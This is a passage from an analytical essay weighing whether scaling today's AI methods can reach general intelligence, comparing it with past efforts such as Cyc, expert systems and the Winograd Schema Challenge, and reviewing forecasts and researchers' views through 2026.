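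They guessed too low on cybersecurity and revenue, and too high on software repairs and public concern. The results for FrontierMath and software repairs are less impressive than they look, because o3's scores of 24% and 72% came out while the survey was still new. Flaws in the test may also partly account for the gap on software repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which OpenAI found that at least 59% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that hasn't seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%.

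The best-known detailed forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, has had mixed results. Published in April 2025, it describes AI speeding up its own development until it is far more capable than people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues from METR's finding at Anthropic that the real speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

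The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the same scenario with OpenAI's data on tasks that its own researchers give to AI. In that data, the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied, and the gap was widening. METR's and OpenAI's results can both be right, because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, where the acceleration that METR reported took place, and four months is a short time to judge a trend.

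### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of today's bet on scaling is that larger runs of existing methods will be enough to reach general intelligence. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have a design that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to this view in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more appears to bring predictable gains without limit. He counts inference compute among these resources, along with training compute and data, so his claim is broader than the 2020 formula supports.

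The weaker version is that scaling will be enough if steady refinements continue at about their past rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added up growth in compute, growth in the efficiency of algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for changes such as letting a model work through a problem step by step or use tools. He thought these trends together made it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. This version is easier to defend after the events of 2024 to 2026, since reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning are refinements of the kind he had in mind. It is also harder to refute, because almost any new method can count as a refinement once it has worked. Its proponents should therefore say beforehand which refinements they expect and how soon, as Aschenbrenner did with his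 three trends.

Some people have moved away from the strong version of this belief. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest advocates of larger networks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers.

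## How today's case compares with the earlier ones

Defenders of today's bet on scaling can cite five facts to set it apart from the earlier cases, but most have precedents there that make them weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers measured a trend before companies spent heavily, money can buy the input, customers pay for the results, one method handles many kinds of task, and the programs learn what they know instead of needing people to write it down.

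### A measured trend came first

Dostert guessed that a hundred rules would be enough for translation, and Lenat arrived at 10 million facts by estimating how much an adult knows. Neither had measured how performance changed with the number of rules or facts. OpenAI's researchers had measured how performance changed with scale by 2020, before anyone built a model as large as GPT-4.

Chess also had a curve, though. Thompson used his matches to estimate fairly accurately how deep a machine had to search to compete for the world title, but the resulting machine could play only chess. A sound curve can justify the spending without supporting any conclusion about general intelligence.

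One reply, from Branwen's argument for the scaling hypothesis, is that people write about nearly everything, so predicting text well takes much more than playing chess does. Bar-Hillel's example illustrates this. A program guessing the next word after "The box was in the pen, next to the" will do better if it expects a teddy bear rather than an inkstand, and for that it needs something that functions as knowledge of how big boxes and pens are.

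But the loss is an average over every word, so it barely changes with this kind of success. Suppose that reading "pen" correctly raises the probability of the right next word from 1% to 4%. The loss on that word falls by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. If such a word comes up once in a thousand, the average loss falls by 0.0014. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times more compute lowers the average by about 0.05, or 36 times as much. That improvement could include a lot of new common sense or almost none, and nobody can tell which from the curve. Thompson knew what a rating point meant, though his measure was much narrower.

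The 2020 curve also describes only pre-training, and the measured laws for the newer uses of compute are weaker. The other well-known curves, such as METR's time horizon, plot ability against the date. They combine the effects of bigger budgets, better algorithms and new ideas, so they don't show what more compute alone would achieve. Extrapolating them is closer to Simon and Newell's reasoning in 1957, when they expected progress to continue because research was moving quickly, although today's measurements are far better than anything they had.

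### What another unit costs

Compute keeps getting cheaper, unlike the human time needed to write XCON's rules and Cyc's assertions. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, gives his estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and that training algorithms have become three to six times more efficient each year over the past decade.

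However, bigger budgets have supplied most of the growth in compute. Falling prices alone would take 17 years to increase compute a thousandfold, compared with five years at the recent rate of fourfold growth a year. Budgets can't keep growing this fast. The four largest investors planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, and seven more years of growth at that rate would take their annual spending past the current output of the US economy. Better algorithms could keep progress going for longer, but a claim that relies on them is the weaker version of the scaling claim.

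AI developers may run out of training text before they run out of money. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a typical large model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens of text and that all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. Under DeepMind's 2022 rule, each tenfold increase in compute requires 3.2 times more text. The next tenfold increase would therefore take more than 60 trillion tokens, at least twice LeCun's estimate of all public text online.

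Companies have responded partly by training on tasks, which brings back some of the old problem. People write many of the tasks, build the programs that check the answers, and judge the answers that no program can check. This looks somewhat like entering knowledge into Cyc, and the time per item can be similar. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis could produce only three pairs an hour when he wrote test sentences for a language-understanding challenge in 2010. That is 20 minutes a pair, compared with 12 minutes for one Cyc axiom in 1995.

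The comparison is fair when a person has to write or mark every item, but much less so when a program does the marking. A model can attempt the same programming task thousands of times without further human work, and one proof-checking program can mark any number of attempted proofs. So the cost of human labour should hold back progress most on open-ended work, such as designing a useful experiment. METR also found models weakest on open-ended tasks.

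### Paying customers

Epoch AI estimates that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies grew about 4.8 times in 2025. Nobody paid Rosenblatt or the makers of the General Problem Solver on anything like this scale for their results.

Expert systems did save companies money, though. DEC saved tens of millions of dollars a year with XCON. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, saving an estimated $10 million a year, and nearly every major American corporation had an AI group. Within a few years sales had slumped. DuPont's savings come to about $100,000 a year per system, which was good value for a small program but had nothing to do with general intelligence.

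Each expert system needed its own rules, while millions of people now use the same few AI models for law, programming, homework and much else. Revenue from these models also helps to pay for larger versions, whereas XCON's savings mostly justified maintaining XCON. But that revenue covers only part of the cost. In 2025 the four biggest investors in data centres, most of which are not the AI companies themselves, spent more than 13 times the AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of that year.

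Revenue shows that people find current AI useful, and it can fund further scaling, but it can't show whether scaling will produce general intelligence. Epoch AI quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models get more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect general AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI largely agreed but thought revenue might be a counterexample.

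### One method for many tasks

GPS eventually solved eleven kinds of problem, but someone had to specify each one by hand. A language model can translate, write programs and answer exam questions after a single course of training, and its users describe new tasks in ordinary words. This difference bears more directly on general intelligence than the other four.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. A month before the announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that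 people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. McCune's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture came from a program that only searched for proofs, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about cooking.

Elon Musk, who has invested heavily in AI, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply from two days later. He wrote that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot came close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training, and implied that robots fall short of cats too.

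Some readers objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson, which is a good point. They also objected that driverless taxis already carry passengers, but that doesn't answer LeCun, who was talking about cars that can go anywhere a human driver can.

LeCun's complaint is also an old one, close to Good's point about the lizard. It is a serious objection to judging a model's generality by how many benchmarks it passes. Benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody can write down and mark, and those are the tasks language models do best. A model that passes a hundred such tests has shown great breadth, but only within one part of what people do, as GPS did with its puzzles.

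Today's models can handle a far wider range of problems than GPS could, and that range has kept growing. LeCun's examples show that these models don't yet have general intelligence, but leave open whether more compute or more video will provide what is missing.

### Lenat's sentences

The last difference, that programs now learn their knowledge, is the easiest to test because Lenat made a clear claim about it in 1995. He asked how a program could tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and who they are if "feared" is changed to "advocated". He also used Bar-Hillel's example of the box and pen. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", but that the task becomes trivial for a program that knows a few things about police and demonstrators. Another example was a typing error in which Huck rests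 his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". Counting which words occur together would favour "sock", because it often appears with "toes".

Terry Winograd had used a version of the police sentence, about city councilmen who refused the demonstrators a permit, in his 1972 thesis. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed sentences of this kind as a test for AI. His best known is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase instead of the trophy. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as which noun comes first, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words appear together, which was the kind of statistics Lenat had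 dismissed.

A language model can take the test without any entry about trophies or suitcases:

1. It replaces "it" with "the trophy" and calculates how probable the resulting sentence is.
2. It does the same with "the suitcase".
3. It chooses the more probable sentence.

Scores rose very quickly once researchers used models that had learned from large amounts of text. The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) and the others from Kocijan and colleagues:

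| Date | System | Score (guessing gives 50%, people about 95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only competition, on 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First to beat guessing on the standard sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Larger language model with more extra training | 90.1% |

The 2016 winner probably got 35 of 60 answers right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entries relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only what the published examples needed, and they did no better than chance on new examples. McCarthy had criticized expert systems for the same weakness, though these were small programs and their failure is weak evidence of how Cyc would have done.

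So a method that learned from text passed the test, and systems built on hand-written knowledge failed it. But several people had warned that the test might prove less than it seemed to. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that it would only encourage clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2022 Davis and his colleagues, including the critic Gary Marcus, decided that Hofstadter had been right, and that solving these sentences does not show that a system has common sense.

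Some pairs broke the rules because a common word association gave away the answer. In one, either a tree or a roof needs to be "repaired", and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. An earlier study had found 37 such sentences among the 273. These sentences alone can't explain the result. A program that scores 90.1% gets 246 right, so even if it got all 37 of these right, it also answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%. Another study pointed to lenient marking, leftover clues in the sentences, and test knowledge that had leaked into the training text. When its researchers corrected for these, scores dropped significantly.

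Scores depend heavily on how the test is marked. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it scores 50% if each sentence is marked separately and zero if it must get both right to earn credit. Under the second rule, a program that is right on 90% of sentences would score anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how its errors are spread across the pairs.

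*WinoWhat* (2025) reworded the sentences in a much larger set of the same type, and every model it tested did worse. Memorising the originals explained very little of the drop, so the models' reasoning was probably weaker than their scores had suggested. Rewording can mislead people too. When the permit sentence begins with "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", readers usually take "they" to mean the demonstrators, even when the verb after it is "feared". A fair test of rewording therefore needs human scores for comparison.

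The people who set the Winograd Schema Challenge had believed that a program able to solve its sentences would know much else and have a way to learn more. AI researchers had once hoped something similar about chess, but this time the winners had more general successors. Companies kept enlarging these later models, which went on to hold conversations, translate and write programs. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) criticized the successful systems for having shown no other ability to understand language. That criticism was reasonable then but is no longer true.

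Because of doubts about marking and leakage, the 2019 scores alone are rather weak evidence against Lenat. The best evidence is his own judgement in 2023 that language models often understood English better than Cyc did. Lenat was probably right that resolving such sentences takes something like knowledge of the world, but he was wrong that people would have to write that knowledge down first.

However, nobody can look up a learned fact in a language model the way they could find the sentence about suitcases in Cyc. This makes errors harder to find and remove, and it is one reason people still disagree about what the models know.

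### The argument from past failure

Some people think the details of today's case matter less than the record, since similar promises have failed every time. An article in The Conversation makes this argument about current language models. It traces the disappointments that followed the Navy's claims for the perceptron and warns that many of the old problems remain. It also repeats the "average human being" forecast, which Minsky denied making, and so makes the early promises look worse than the evidence supports.

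Laplace's rule of succession quantifies this argument. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*, and that before any attempts every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of *p* under these weights is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)^*n*. These integrals are 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) and 1/(*n* + 1), so the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). With *s* successes in *n* attempts, it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

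The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on which cases go in:

| Cases counted | Successes | Chance for the next one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptrons; GPS; translation and toy worlds; expert systems and the Fifth Generation; Cyc | 0 of 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| The same, with the two pairs counted separately | 0 of 7 | 1/9, or 11% |
| The five, plus chess machines and statistical speech recognition | 2 of 7 | 1/3, or 33% |
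| Only Cyc and the Fifth Generation | 0 of 2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Only Cyc | 0 of 1 | 1/3, or 33% |

None of these lists is obviously the right one. The five failures include projects that were never bets on general intelligence, such as Dostert's translation program and most expert systems. The list of seven counts as successes two methods that kept improving with more compute, but each only had to master one field, so the 1/3 it gives is the chance of reaching a much easier goal. Cyc, the clearest scaling bet, also gives 1/3 when taken alone, but only because one failure is very little evidence.

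The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Before any cases are counted, Laplace's rule gives a new method an even chance of producing general intelligence, which is generous. A starting average of 10% (equivalent to assuming nine earlier failures where Laplace's rule assumes one) would give 1 in 15 after five failures.

All five earlier methods failed, but any list made today would show only failures, however good the next method is. If one had succeeded, people would not still be arguing about whether a method can. The number of serious attempts that have failed is still some evidence, because a long list suggests that the problem is hard.

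The rule also treats the cases as interchangeable, which the differences discussed above give reasons to doubt. One way to account for those differences is to convert 1/7 to odds of 1 to 6, then multiply by how much more likely today's evidence would be if scaling were going to work than if it weren't. If the evidence would be three times as likely, the chance rises to 1/3, and if ten times, to about 63%. Thompson's curve is a reason to choose a small multiplier, since chess produced a curve without leading to general intelligence. The breadth of today's models is a reason to choose a larger one, since none of the earlier failures had comparable breadth. The record of failure is a reason to start with low odds, but most of the disagreement is about how much today's evidence should raise them.

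### What researchers expect now

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who contributed to the report, criticised the vast investments in scaling.

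According to The Decoder, 67% of the survey's respondents were academics and 53% were North American, so the companies that do most of the scaling had little representation. The answers also predate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, and researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted AI milestones far too late. Still, 76% is a large majority, and the question covered every current approach, not only language models.

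The question was also about the strong version of the bet. Someone who expects general AI within ten years from scaling plus refinements could honestly have answered "unlikely", and Sutskever's remarks later that year suggest he might have been one such person. The result is good evidence that few researchers accept the strong version, but it tells us little about how many accept the weaker version, which allows for refinements.

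In September 2025, Sutton told Patel that large language models are a dead end, which surprised people who had read "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for making them larger. In Patel's summary, published in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture. The summary adds that this architecture will learn as it goes, as people and animals do, with no separate training phase. Sutton also objects that the models depend on data that people produced, which won't keep growing with compute. By his own essay's standard, that dependence makes them more like Cyc than like programs that learn Go by playing against themselves.

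Patel replied a week later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), that imitation learning and trial-and-error learning are continuous. In his view, predicting the next token is a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes one move and immediately learns how well it did. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a sensible way to start. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build systems that work much as Sutton wants. If Patel is right, Sutton could be correct about the final design but wrong that language models are a dead end.

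LeCun's argument in November 2026 was about the type of data. He concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. A large model learns from 60 to 90 terabytes of text, at three bytes per token.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion needs more support. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, so a byte of vision holds much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind also develop normal intelligence with a small fraction of the data. And the companies now train many of their models on images and through trial and error as well as on text. LeCun may still be right that something essential is missing, but his examples of robots and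 cats are better evidence for that than the byte count.

People on the other side have mostly given dates. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, and that Meta's AI chief said in late November that AI would overtake human intelligence in a little over a year. Neither explained there which method would achieve this or whether that method still lacked anything, so their remarks are forecasts more than arguments for scaling. Both have worked in the industry. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of a related hope, that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that their abilities take off.

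Genewein's essay takes a position between these two. He thinks that once AGI exists, running it faster and in many more copies might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence, but that scaling doesn't guarantee every ability such a system would need. He lists the same weaknesses as Sutton and LeCun, including difficulty learning continually, modelling the world and forming really new concepts. He says researchers have not agreed on whether developing existing designs will fix these weaknesses or entirely new approaches are needed.

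That disagreement may be hard to settle even in hindsight. Suppose a company gets a transformer to keep learning after release by changing how some of its weights update. Supporters of scaling could call this another refinement, and Sutton could call it the new architecture he had said was necessary.
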